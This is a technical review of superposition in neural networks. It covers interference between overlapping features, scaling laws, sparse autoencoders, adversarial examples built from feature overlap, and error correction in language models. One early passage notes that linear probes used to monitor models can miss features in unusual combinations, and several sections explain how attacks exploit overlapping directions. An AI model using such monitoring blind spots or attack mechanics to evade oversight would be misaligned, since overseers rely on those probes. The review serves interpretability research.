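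The activations may still contain the information despite these failures. Compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, offers nonlinear methods that recover every set of k active features from a width of order k log(d/k). One method picks the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all lists that would produce the observed activations. *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (2011) proves that any method that must also handle approximately sparse signals needs at least this many linear measurements, up to a constant factor.

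The directions still have to be suitable, as random ones usually are. Shi and colleagues describe an unsuitable set of three directions in a plane, each 120 degrees from the others. These add up to zero, so an input with all three features equally active produces the same activations as an input with none, and no method can tell the two apart.

Linear readouts need a width of order k², while sparse recovery needs only order k, so a network can misread a feature even when its activations contain enough information to identify it. A network that used several steps to work out which features are active could avoid some of these errors. The gap also affects linear probes, the readouts that researchers train to detect particular features when monitoring a model. A probe that works on thousands of ordinary texts may still fail on an unusual combination of features. As Shi and colleagues point out,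 a probe's failure doesn't show that the feature is absent.

### Does interference explain why wider models have lower loss?

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that interference between features is an important reason why larger language models have lower loss. They adapted a toy model from Anthropic that compresses a long list of feature values into m numbers and then tries to restore the list. When one feature is active, it interferes with every other feature by adding their overlap to that feature's readout. The overlaps are about 1/√m in size and the loss is the squared error, so the loss should fall as 1/m.

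Changing how strongly training pulled the weights toward zero controlled how many features the network represented. When the network represented all the features, the loss fell roughly as 1/m, whether the features' frequencies declined exponentially, linearly or as a power law. When it represented only the most common features, most of the loss came from the features it did not represent, and how quickly the loss fell depended on how common those features were.

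The 1/m rule fails when feature frequencies decline steeply enough. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i<sup>α</sup>, the loss falls roughly as 1/m when α is at most 1.5, and roughly as 1/m<sup>2(α − 1)</sup>, which is faster, when α is larger. For tokens in ordinary text, α is close to 1.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from its row in the matrix that turns the final residual stream into predictions. The mean squared overlap of these directions fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m<sup>0.91 ± 0.04</sup>. From published results for Chinchilla, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. Both exponents are close to 1, although each falls short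 by about twice its stated error.

Shi and colleagues caution that a matching exponent doesn't identify the mechanism. The overlap measurements cover only the last matrix, and the loss may come from elsewhere in the network. Averaging over m neurons with independent errors could also produce a 1/m law without superposition. Liu and colleagues mention a theory of this kind but think it applies mainly to networks that are large for their task. Wider models in the four families also usually have more layers, so some of the improvement that Liu and colleagues attribute to width may come from depth.

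Later fits separate the effects of width and depth. The formula for Chinchilla's loss with a separate depth term gave a width exponent of 0.98. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) fitted the losses of Pythia and Chinchilla with a sum of terms for training time, width and depth, and the fits were good. But they fixed the exponents in advance, so the fits show only that a 1/m term is compatible with the data. They estimated Pythia's width and depth terms from just six models, and they call this evidence less conclusive than the evidence on training time. In Farseer, a third family, width is exactly proportional to depth, so fitting its losses can't separate the two terms.

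Liu and Gore also discuss a rival explanation, in which models learn common skills before rare ones and the loss follows a power law because the skills' frequencies do. If that explanation is right, the exponent should change with the data. If interference is responsible, the exponent should stay near 1 for a wide range of data, and only the size of the term should change. Training language models of several widths on data with different feature frequencies could help decide between the two.

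Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, tested the theory further in the toy model, with 10,000 features of which 50 were active on average. They treated interference as Gaussian noise with variance roughly proportional to k/m. The loss fell as 1/m only above a critical width of order k log(d/k). Below that width, the network gave some features almost no direction, even though all were equally common, and extra width reduced the loss only slowly. The Gaussian calculation predicted the transition and the shape of the loss curve, but somewhat overestimated the loss of the wider networks. Guo and colleagues note that the Gaussian approximation ignores the fine structure of the directions and overestimates the largest interference. They haven't checked whether language models show the same transition.

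They also tried features of unequal frequency and found that common features took up more of the available dimensions and received less interference, while rare features were the last to get directions of their own. Rarer features also tended to have larger overlaps in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The typical noise of √(k/m) therefore probably underestimates the noise for rare features. For example, a model may measure whether a text is in French much more precisely than whether it describes a rare poison.

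## When overlapping features act together

Typical interference from k active features grows as √k if their contributions have random signs, but as k if the contributions all have the same sign. With 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, it is about 0.16 in the first case and 1.6 in the second. Interference of 0.5 is enough to make an absent feature look present. It typically reaches that level at about 1,000 active features if the signs are random, but at 32 if they are all the same.

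Even a slight imbalance between positive and negative overlaps does harm. If 60 of the features that occur together push a readout up and 40 push it down, the surplus of 20 adds 0.31 to the readout, twice the typical random interference. The overlaps no longer change after training, so the total interference depends on which features appear in the same input.

### Three features that cancel

Alignment can also erase features that are present, as with the three directions 120 degrees apart that Shi and colleagues describe. Each pair has an overlap of −1/2, so if only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the three readouts are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. Neurons that replace negative totals with zero turn these into 1, 0 and 0. The network therefore reads three features from two dimensions without error, as long as they appear one at a time.

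If two features are active, each of their readouts drops to 1/2, and if all three are equally active, they cancel. Adding the same amount to all three values never changes the activations, so values of 3, 2 and 2 can't be distinguished from 1, 0 and 0.

How much this matters depends on how often the features are active together. If each feature is active on 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others, all three are active together on about one input in a million. But if they always occur together with equal values, the network misses them every time.

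### Sharing a direction or taking opposite ones

Training can adapt the features' directions to which features occur together. In the simplest case, two features, A and B, share one dimension, and each is either present (1) or absent (0). The network can either give them the same direction and make each readout the average of the two values, or give them opposite directions and replace negative readouts with zero.

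| Features present | Readouts of A and B, same direction | Readouts of A and B, opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Only A | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
| Only B | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 1 |

When two features share the same direction, each supplies half of its own readout and half of the other's, so interference adds to the signal when both are present. When their directions are opposite, the readout is perfect if only one feature is present but fails completely if both are.

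Suppose each of two features is present with probability p, and a share q of its appearances coincide with the other's. The average squared error, summed over both features, is p(1 − q) if they share a direction and 2pq if they have opposite ones. Sharing a direction therefore gives less error when q is above one third and more when q is below it. A real network has more options, such as adding a constant to each readout, so this threshold isn't a general rule. Shi and colleagues stress that the outcome depends on the training objective as well as on the correlation.

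### Words that support one another

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues studied the effect with real text in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026). They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding words like "the" and "of". Each of about 1.6 million training examples was a list of zeros and ones showing which of these words appeared in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They trained autoencoders to compress each list into a few hundred numbers and then restore it. To restore a word, the autoencoder takes a readout along that word's direction, adds a constant, and replaces negative results with zero.

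Directions can have any length here. If a word's direction has squared length a, the word contributes a times its own value to its readout, and interference from other words has to supply the rest. In a purely linear autoencoder whose data vary in no more independent ways than it has dimensions, the best solution gives

interference with feature i = (1 − a) × f<sub>i</sub>

so the other words supply exactly what is missing. In the example with A and B, a is 1/2. Real text has too many independent variations for this to hold exactly, but a limited number of patterns explain much of its variation.

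Relying on correlated words also takes much smaller weights. If each of 10,000 words needs a direction of length about 1, the squared lengths add up to about 10,000, compared with 200 in the linear solution with 200 dimensions. Weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero during training, should therefore favor arrangements in which correlated words support one another.

Prieto and colleagues found this pattern. With 200 dimensions, words formed clusters by topic or type, such as sports, verbs and proper names. With 800 dimensions, the clusters were weaker without weight decay and reappeared when the researchers added it. The months lay in order around a circle because January appears with February and December more often than with August. A linear readout recovered 98 percent of the variance of the months, although no two months had directions at right angles.

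When "Christmas" is the only word in the input, the autoencoder restores it with a value of 0.2 instead of 1. "December" and "day" raise the value when they are also present, and interference made the result more accurate in 81 percent of the test examples that contained "Christmas". The autoencoder depends even more on context to restore "Beatles". It hardly restores the word at all when it appears alone, but on ordinary test examples it explains more than half of the variance in "Beatles" and the band members' surnames.

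This creates a risk that the autoencoder will output "Beatles" whenever an article mentions related words. It mostly avoids this by adding a negative constant, which keeps the total from rising above zero when only the related words are present. The constant also weakens the response when a word appears among words it doesn't usually appear with. Prieto and colleagues give "mbar", a unit of air pressure, as an extreme case. Words like "barometric" help the autoencoder restore "mbar" in every test example that contains it, and without such words the autoencoder can't restore it.

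The benefit therefore lasts only while features in new inputs are correlated as they were in the training data. In the two-feature example, an input with A alone gives readouts of 0.5 for both features, so the network underestimates A and partly detects B, which is absent. Correlation helps when the features that raise a readout usually accompany the feature being measured, but it hurts when they appear without that feature, when they cancel one another, or when an input combines features in a way that was rare in training. As with shared noise in the brain, both the direction and the amount of interference matter.

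Not every word depended on its neighbors in the same way. In an autoencoder with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear readout could explain at least half of the variance of the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words reached that level only with the help of the step that removes negative values. Some words that the autoencoder restored badly still lay in the right cluster, so a sensible position among related words is poor evidence that a network represents a feature accurately. (These are small networks with one task, and Prieto and colleagues don't claim that they capture everything in a language model, though a two-layer transformer they trained showed similar clusters and circles.)

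### Small changes that all push the same way

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it, though a person would not. Overlapping features could make adversarial examples easy to create. Suppose a network represents 100,000 features along random directions in 4,096 dimensions, and an attacker can change every feature's value as long as the squared changes add up to at most 0.1².

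An attacker raises one readout the most by changing each feature in proportion to its overlap with that readout. The squared overlaps, including the feature's overlap of 1 with itself, add up to about 1 + 100,000/4,096, or 25.4. The readout then rises by 0.1 × √25.4, or about 0.5, compared with at most 0.1 if the features did not overlap. The readout's own feature changes by only 0.02, and the others typically change by about 0.0003 each. A random change of the same total size would typically move the readout by 0.0016, about 1/300 as much.

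Random disturbances nearly cancel in this network, so it would look very reliable in a test with random noise. The calculation overstates what most attackers can do, because they can't control each feature separately by changing pixels or words.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that this mechanism is a major cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one. They trained 30 copies of Anthropic's toy model, which compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions, and varied how often the features were active. When features were rarer, the model represented more of them per dimension and was easier to attack. Vulnerability dipped, however, at the point where the model arranged its features in opposite pairs, so the arrangement of the overlaps evidently matters as well as their number.

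### Predicting an attack from the directions

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a task in which they could calculate the right answer after any change to the input. Each input contains some evidence for each of several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. A small linear network compresses this evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one.

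They proved what the strongest attack of a given size looks like. To make the network choose class B instead of class A, the attacker should change each piece of evidence in proportion to how far its direction points along

(direction of B) − (direction of A)

Evidence for an unrelated class C also changes if C's direction overlaps with this difference. A standard attack method, which searches for harmful changes step by step, found almost the same attacks as the calculation. The cosine similarity between the two sets, which is 1 for identical directions and averages about 0 for random ones, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

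Shi and colleagues note that the formula alone doesn't show that superposition causes the vulnerability. The formula holds for any linear network of this kind, with or without overlap, so the close match is weaker evidence than it seems. The controls run by Stevinson and colleagues are more informative. Attacks succeeded more often as they increased the number of classes per dimension. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. When they forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes didn't change the evidence for that class.

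They then tested whether an attack designed for one network also works on another that started from different random weights. When the pieces of evidence were uncorrelated, different networks arranged the classes differently, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. When the classes occurred in pairs, 33 percent transferred. In a third version, the classes formed a circle in which neighbors tended to occur together. All the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98 percent of attacks transferred.

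Averaging several networks can protect against an attack on one of them when the data are uncorrelated, because most of the networks would resist the attack and could outvote the one it fools. The correlations in the circular data make training runs share the same error, so nearly all the networks would fail together. Real data have many correlations, so the circular case may be more realistic, though the toy task can't establish how closely real networks resemble it.

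### Attacks on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues next trained vision transformers on four standard image datasets. They inserted a narrow layer just before the final classification and compared two lists of numbers for each successful attack. The first list showed how far the altered pixels pushed the network toward each class. The second showed how much each class's direction overlapped with the target class's direction minus the original class's direction. They excluded the original and target classes because an attack changes those by design.

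In one example, an attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also pushed it away from "horse" and toward "ship", as the overlaps predicted. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the average correlation between the two lists was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100. Networks trained from different random starts had similar patterns of overlap, and classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, were closer together.

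This effect doesn't require a narrow layer. When Stevinson and colleagues increased the weight decay in a version without one, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95 percent of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay, which encouraged related words to support one another in the autoencoders, may therefore also make a classifier's interference easier to exploit.

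These experiments explain the form of the attacks better than they explain why the networks are vulnerable. Shi and colleagues point out that the CIFAR-10 transformers had similarly low adversarial robustness at every width of the narrow layer. When that layer had 10 dimensions for the 10 classes, overlaps between the class directions accounted for little of the attacks' structure, yet the attacks still worked. The attacks may have relied on overlapping features in earlier layers, which the experiment didn't measure, or on something other than overlap. Stevinson and colleagues conclude only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, and leave open whether it is necessary.

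### Interference or fragile features?

In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, that adversarial examples exploit faint features in pictures that help to predict the right class but that a small change can reverse. Under this explanation, training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using these features.

In one experiment, they altered pictures slightly until a network misclassified them, labelled each picture with that wrong class, and trained a new network on the result. The labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network classified ordinary pictures correctly far more often than chance. The alterations must therefore have contained something useful for recognizing real pictures.

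Gorton and Lewis reply that interference could produce the same result. An attack that makes a dog look like a cat to the network works by activating a combination of features the network really uses, and a new network could learn from that combination. If they are right, the experiment fits both explanations.

The toy task separates the explanations better. Fragile features belong to the data, so attacks on them should transfer between networks that learned the same task from the same kind of data. When the evidence was uncorrelated, almost no attacks transferred, and giving the network enough dimensions stopped the attacks even though the task hadn't changed. In this setting, the vulnerability must come from how the network arranges its features. But Stevinson and colleagues built the task so that all the evidence was genuine and none of it was fragile in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, so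 the result can't rule out fragile features as the more common cause in photographs.

A decisive test would change how much a real network's features overlap while keeping the features the same, and check whether the network becomes harder to attack. Gorton and Lewis say they have no method for doing this.

### What robust training removes

Researchers can also do the reverse experiment, making a network robust and then looking for changes in its features. The usual method is adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data. In Gorton and Lewis's toy models, it reduced both vulnerability to attacks and the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, the average interference between features was twice as large in the ordinary model as in the robust one.

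In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that robust networks have less overlap because they give up fragile features, which would connect the two explanations. He used the same toy model but made 30 of the 100 features strong by multiplying their values by 6, and the other 70 weak by multiplying theirs by 0.2. Adversarial training made the model drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels he tried. At two of these levels, a model with ordinary training kept all 100 features.

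The match is perfect partly because Elimadi made the difference so large. With these settings, the attacks could change an input by roughly 1, a tenth of the average input length, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2. An attack could overwrite a weak feature several times over, so training was unlikely to keep it. The experiment does show how both explanations could be true. Fragile features take up room in the network and interfere with the others, and removing them leaves less interference for an attacker to exploit. Whether the fragile features in photographs behave like these weak ones remains untested.

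For real networks, the evidence conflicts. Gorton and Lewis examined versions of the image classifier ResNet18 trained against adversarial attacks of different strengths. Since nobody knows such a network's true features, they used sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions and reconstruct the network's activations as a sum of only a few at a time. Ideally, each direction corresponds to one feature. With the same number of directions in use, the more robust networks' activations were easier to reconstruct, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In the network's last stage, the stronger of two attack methods also raised the average number of active directions from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks activate many interfering features.

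Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used sparse autoencoders differently and got a different answer. They calculated each direction's share p<sub>i</sub> of the total activity and defined the effective number of features as

F = exp(−Σ p<sub>i</sub> ln p<sub>i</sub>)

If 1,000 directions share the activity equally, F is 1,000. If one direction has half of it and the other 999 share the rest equally, F is only about 63. The paper's measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. Adversarial training sometimes raised this measure, even as the network became more robust. It tended to raise it when the task was simple and the network had capacity to spare, and to lower it when the task was hard or the network was small.

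Such increases would be hard to explain if superposition were the main cause of vulnerability. But reconstruction error and F measure different things, and Shi and colleagues note that nobody has tested what else might make a robust network's activations easier to reconstruct. Both measures also depend on sparse autoencoders finding roughly the right features.

### Sparse autoencoders can merge correlated features

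That assumption is weakest for features that occur together. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that a sparse autoencoder mixes correlated features when it is limited to too few directions at a time. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and are both active with a value of 1, but the autoencoder can use only one direction. A direction that matches the first feature misses the second and leaves a squared error of 1. A direction halfway between them reconstructs their sum exactly. If the features occur together often enough, training favors the mixture.

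Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial activations with known features. One small example had five perpendicular features, with an average of two active at a time, and the fifth tended to occur with each of the other four. An autoencoder that used an average of two directions at a time recovered all five features. When it could use only 1.8, the directions for the other four features each took on some of the fifth, even though training started from the correct solution. When the researchers made the correlations negative, those four directions took on a negative amount of the fifth instead. They suggest that, by analogy, a direction for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative amount of a Harry Potter feature.

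Reconstruction error can't reveal the mistake, because the wrong directions give a lower error than the true features. In a larger example with 50 features, 11 were active on average, but the autoencoder could use only five directions. Its mixed directions gave an error of 2.73, while the true features under the same limit gave 4.88. Raising the limit to 11 partway through training didn't fully repair an autoencoder that had started with too low a limit. Setting the limit too high also caused mixing, though many directions remained correct.

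In real models, nobody knows the right limit on active directions per token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring the average overlap between the directions an autoencoder has learned, ignoring signs, because directions become more alike when the same features are mixed into many of them. In the artificial data, this overlap was smallest at the correct limit. In two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply at limits below about 200, and the autoencoders were most useful for detecting known properties of text at about that limit. Many publicly available autoencoders use fewer than 100 active directions per token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out limits that are clearly too low, because in some layers the overlap hardly changes over a wide range of limits.

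Other common tests may miss the problem too. Shi and colleagues describe experiments with sparse autoencoders whose directions stayed random or nearly random. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on a test of how well a short description predicts when a direction is active, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

All this makes it hard to check how independent a network's features are. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main examples, the true features were perpendicular, and the overlap came entirely from the autoencoder. In Prieto and colleagues' networks, words that occurred together had overlapping directions in the network itself. If a sparse autoencoder trained on a language model gives "Christmas" and "December" similar directions, the language model may represent them that way, or the autoencoder may have blended them because they often appear together.

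## How networks suppress noise instead of averaging it

When a layer reads overlapping features, it passes some interference on to the next layer, which adds its own. Averaging makes each error smaller but never removes it, so errors can still build up over many layers. A network avoids this if each step moves a slightly wrong value back to a clean one, which engineers call restoring the signal. Schrödinger's gene keeps its shape in a similar way, because small jolts cause no lasting changes that could accumulate. Restoring can work far better than averaging, but only while the noise stays below a limit.

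### A unit with a threshold

A unit that outputs 1 if its input is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise can remove noise from a signal that should be either 0 or 1. If noise turns a 0 into 0.3, the unit outputs 0, and if noise turns a 1 into 1.3, it outputs 1. But if noise turns a 0 into 0.6, the unit outputs 1, which increases the error from 0.6 to 1.

A gentler unit outputs zero for inputs below 0.5 and leaves larger inputs unchanged. With no signal present, it removes noise of 0.3 but passes noise of 0.6 unchanged. When the signal is present, an input of 1.3 stays at 1.3, so this unit can remove noise only when the signal is absent.

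Restoring the signal at every layer helps more as the number of layers grows. Suppose 96 layers pass on a signal of 0 or 1, and each adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Without correction, the noise grows to 0.1 × √96, or about 0.98, nearly as large as the signal. If every layer resets the signal to 0 or 1 using a threshold of 0.5, a layer makes an error only when its noise exceeds five standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens about three times in ten million. Over all 96 layers, the chance of an error is about three in 100,000. Averaging alone would need about 60 independent copies of the whole chain to match that error rate.

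### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked whether a machine can be reliable if all its parts sometimes fail, including the parts that correct errors. (These were lectures, which appeared in print in 1956.) His basic part is a majority gate, which has three inputs and outputs whatever at least two of them agree on. Suppose the inputs are three copies of one signal, each wrong with probability η independently of the others, and the gate itself fails with probability ε. Two or three copies are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, so the output is wrong with probability

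ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If gates fail 0.5 percent of the time and each copy is wrong 2 percent of the time, the output is wrong 0.62 percent of the time. Another round reduces this to 0.51 percent, close to the gate's own failure rate, which is the lowest it can go. If gates fail 8 percent of the time, the error settles at about 10 percent. If they fail at least one time in six, the output is always less reliable than the inputs, and after enough rounds it is no better than a coin toss.

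Gates that compute something, rather than just copy a signal, have inputs that are supposed to differ, so errors can add up to as much as ε + 3η. Von Neumann therefore alternated computing gates with restoring ones, and proved that this controls errors if each gate fails less than 0.73 percent of the time. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) describes a later proof that a failure rate of one in six is the exact limit for circuits of three-input gates in which each gate feeds only one other. The paper extends the result to gates with any odd number of inputs. With five inputs, the limit is about 23 percent.

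This construction roughly triples the number of gates with each computing step, so 160 steps would take about 10<sup>76</sup> gates. Von Neumann's more practical design replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires. The bundle means "yes" if at least 93 percent of its wires are active and "no" if at most 7 percent are. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. After each computing step, majority gates restore the bundle by turning a share α of active wires into roughly 3α² − 2α³. Applying this formula twice raises 90 percent to 97 percent and then to 99.8 percent.

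In von Neumann's design, if gates fail 0.5 percent of the time, the chance that an operation malfunctions is about 3 percent with 1,000 wires and about 3 in ten billion with 10,000. Averaging over ten times as many wires would make the error only about three times smaller. But if the gates fail more than 1.07 percent of the time, the chance of a malfunction stays above a fixed level no matter how many wires there are. Gacs and Reif (1988) note that the design needs on the order of n log n parts to do the work of n perfect ones, and that stored information decays, so a machine has to maintain it actively.

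Like averaging, this kind of noise suppression depends on independent errors. Each restoring gate's output splits into three identical wires, and if these went into the same gate at the next stage, they would always be wrong together. Von Neumann's design therefore shuffles the wires between stages. He warned that without shuffling, errors may persist or grow instead of cancelling.

An error that most wires share is more dangerous here than in an average. If a common cause makes 60 percent of the wires wrong, repeated restoring raises this to 65 percent, then 72 percent, and eventually nearly 100. Averaging would leave it at 60 percent, which might alert someone to the problem.

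Restoring also limits what a signal can express. Von Neumann considered letting the share of active wires represent a continuous quantity, as the activations of neural networks do. With 20,000 wires, each operation would introduce an error of about 1 percent, and he expected the values to look like random numbers after a moderate number of operations. He thought the nervous system might manage with such signals because in some places it has perhaps only ten connections in sequence from the senses to the muscles, far fewer than the 96 layers of GPT-3.

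### A memory built from noisy neurons

Karbasi, Salavati and colleagues (2013), in *Neural Networks Built from Unreliable Components*, analyzed an associative memory, a neural network that recovers a whole stored pattern from a damaged version. The stored patterns are lists of whole numbers for which certain weighted sums of the entries equal zero. "Constraint" neurons compute these sums. If an entry is wrong, some of the sums are no longer zero, and the constraint neurons signal an error.

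The neurons are noisy, so a constraint neuron only reports an error if its sum is further from zero than a threshold ψ. Its noise is equally likely to have any value between −ν and ν. When the pattern is correct, the probability of a false report is

the larger of 0 and (ν − ψ)/ν

With a threshold of 0.5, noise of up to 0.4 never causes a false report, while noise of up to 0.6 causes one 17 percent of the time. The threshold must not be too high either, or the neuron will miss real errors. If the smallest nonzero weight has size η, a single wrong entry moves the sum by at least η, and the neuron always reports it if η − ψ is at least ν. A threshold can satisfy both conditions if the weakest real signal is at least twice as large as the strongest noise. (Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so it would always leave a small error rate.)

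This memory uses averaging as well as restoring. Each neuron that holds an entry averages the reports it receives and changes the entry only if the average exceeds a second threshold. The simulated network had 400 such neurons in 50 groups, which overlapped so that groups without errors could help the others. The final error was negligible when the share of wrong entries was below a critical level, and grew quickly above it.

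In *Noise Facilitation in Associative Memories of Exponential Capacity* (2014), the same researchers showed that a moderate amount of internal noise can improve recall without reducing the number of patterns the network can store. Without noise, the correction process can get stuck with some errors left. Noise can free it by causing random changes. The network undoes any attempted correction that leaves a group's equations unsatisfied, so it tends to keep the changes that help and drop the others.

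### Why computing with overlapping features needs correction

Besides storing features in superposition, a network may compute in superposition, using overlapping features to calculate new ones, layer after layer. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) cites theoretical work predicting that this requires error correction, because every layer adds interference.

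With 100 of 100,000 features active in 4,096 dimensions, the interference on each readout is about 0.16, compared with a signal of 1. If 96 layers each added this much independently, the total would be about 1.5, more than the signal. Suppose instead that every layer reads all the features, sets each to 0 or 1 with a threshold at 0.5, and writes them along new random directions. The first layer then produces about 70 false features. With 170 features active, interference rises to 0.20, and the second layer produces about 700 false features. By the third layer there are about 13,000 false features, and the original 100 are lost.

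In GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions, the same network would produce only about 0.14 false features across all 96 layers, so the extra width determines whether the computation works. As with von Neumann's gates, restoring works almost perfectly on one side of a limit and fails on the other. Real networks don't reduce every feature to 0 or 1, so their limits are surely different.

### Plateaus and stable regions

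If language models restore their signals, small disturbances to the residual stream should have almost no effect on the output. Researchers have found this pattern, called an "activation plateau", in several models. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) shifted GPT-2 Small's residual stream at layer 6 by increasing distances and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. The probabilities typically changed little at first and then more steadily. This is weak evidence by itself, because they measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows with the square of a small shift in the probabilities and so starts flat even in a network that corrects nothing.

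The ordinary distance between two outputs doesn't have this problem, since it grows linearly when the output changes at a constant rate. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) used this measure in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* on models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. They recorded the residual stream after the first layer at the last token of each of two prompts, then replaced the first prompt's stream with mixtures that moved toward the second's in 50 steps.

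One pair of prompts began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended in "very" or "in". As the mixture of the two changed, the output barely changed, then jumped, then barely changed again. When the prompts were close in meaning, such as two sentences about a cloud of "mist" or "dust" from an old book, the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream has stable regions with sharp boundaries, and that similar prompts usually lie in the same region. A path between dissimilar prompts seems to cross only one boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of neurons in the last layer switch sign along the way.

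They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books. In models with random weights, the output changed at an almost constant rate. The jump appeared during training, became sharper as training continued, and was sharper in larger models. More regions or sharper boundaries between them could explain this. Maps of the residual stream at different points in training clearly show boundaries sharpening, and some suggest that regions split.

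A sharper boundary makes a model more reliable inside a region and less reliable at its edge. If all of the output's change happens within a tenth of the path, the output changes ten times as fast there as it would if the change were spread evenly along the path. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

### More sensitive along features than between them

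A plateau could mean only that a model ignores all small changes, whereas error correction should suppress interference and leave features intact. Earlier work seemed to show this selectivity, because models reacted more to changes along candidate features than along random directions. But Lee and Heimersheim found that the comparison depends heavily on which random directions are used. Completely random directions are unlike anything the network normally produces. An earlier baseline, meant to be fairer, partly subtracted the original activation, and that subtraction has a strong effect of its own. Compared with a baseline that avoided both problems, directions from sparse autoencoders sometimes had more effect and sometimes less.

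Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim instead compared single features with mixtures of two. They constructed candidate features from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The average difference between the activations for such pairs gives a direction for gender. They made 33 directions this way, 14 for concepts like gender and wealth, 10 for natural languages and 9 for programming languages, and used the 318 pairs of directions that overlapped by less than 0.1.

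They then turned the residual stream toward a chosen direction without changing its length. If a is the original activation, d is a direction of length 1 at right angles to it, and θ is the angle, the new activation is

cos θ × a + sin θ × (length of a) × d

They did this at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, at the last token of 30 short web texts, and measured how far the residual stream moved at the second-to-last layer. The plateau "breaks" at the angle where the median movement passes a threshold set separately for each pair of directions.

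For a mixture of two directions, let x be the amount of change along one of them, as a fraction of the amount that breaks the plateau by itself, and let y be the same for the other. The points where the plateau breaks closely follow

x<sup>p</sup> + y<sup>p</sup> = 1

If p is 2, this curve is a circle, so any mixture of the two directions breaks the plateau at the same total size as either direction alone. If p is above 2, the curve bulges outward and a mixture has to be larger. An equal mixture has to be about 5 percent larger at p = 2.3 and about 12 percent larger at p = 3. If p were infinite, the curve would be a square, each direction would have its own threshold, and an equal mixture would have to be 41 percent larger.

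An exponent of 2 isn't enough for error correction in superposition. The response would then depend on at most as many independent directions as the residual stream has dimensions, so the network couldn't single out a much larger number of features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found these exponents in Gemma-2-9B:

| Type of direction | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 |
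| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 |
| Directions chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 |
| Differences between unrelated texts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 |
| Directions in which activations vary most | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 |
| Random directions | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 |

Differences between unrelated texts are the most informative control, because they are differences between real activations and lack only a shared concept. The exponent p for matched prompts also stayed above 2 when the researchers tested five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights, and when they changed the layers, the threshold or the measure of the response. As they rotated the matched-prompt directions toward random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. The main model here was Gemma, which was the exception in Janiak and colleagues' work, so the two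 tests may not measure quite the same thing.

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested a toy network with known features. It has 1,024 neurons and removes random noise from inputs in which two of 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 features are active. Along the true features, p was between 3 and 3.4. Along directions that had an overlap of about 0.8 with the true features, p was between 2.3 and 2.6, so the exponent of 2.3 found in language models may underestimate how selective those models are. But the toy network has only two layers, with random weights and an unusual activation function, and the researchers give little importance to the exact values of p.

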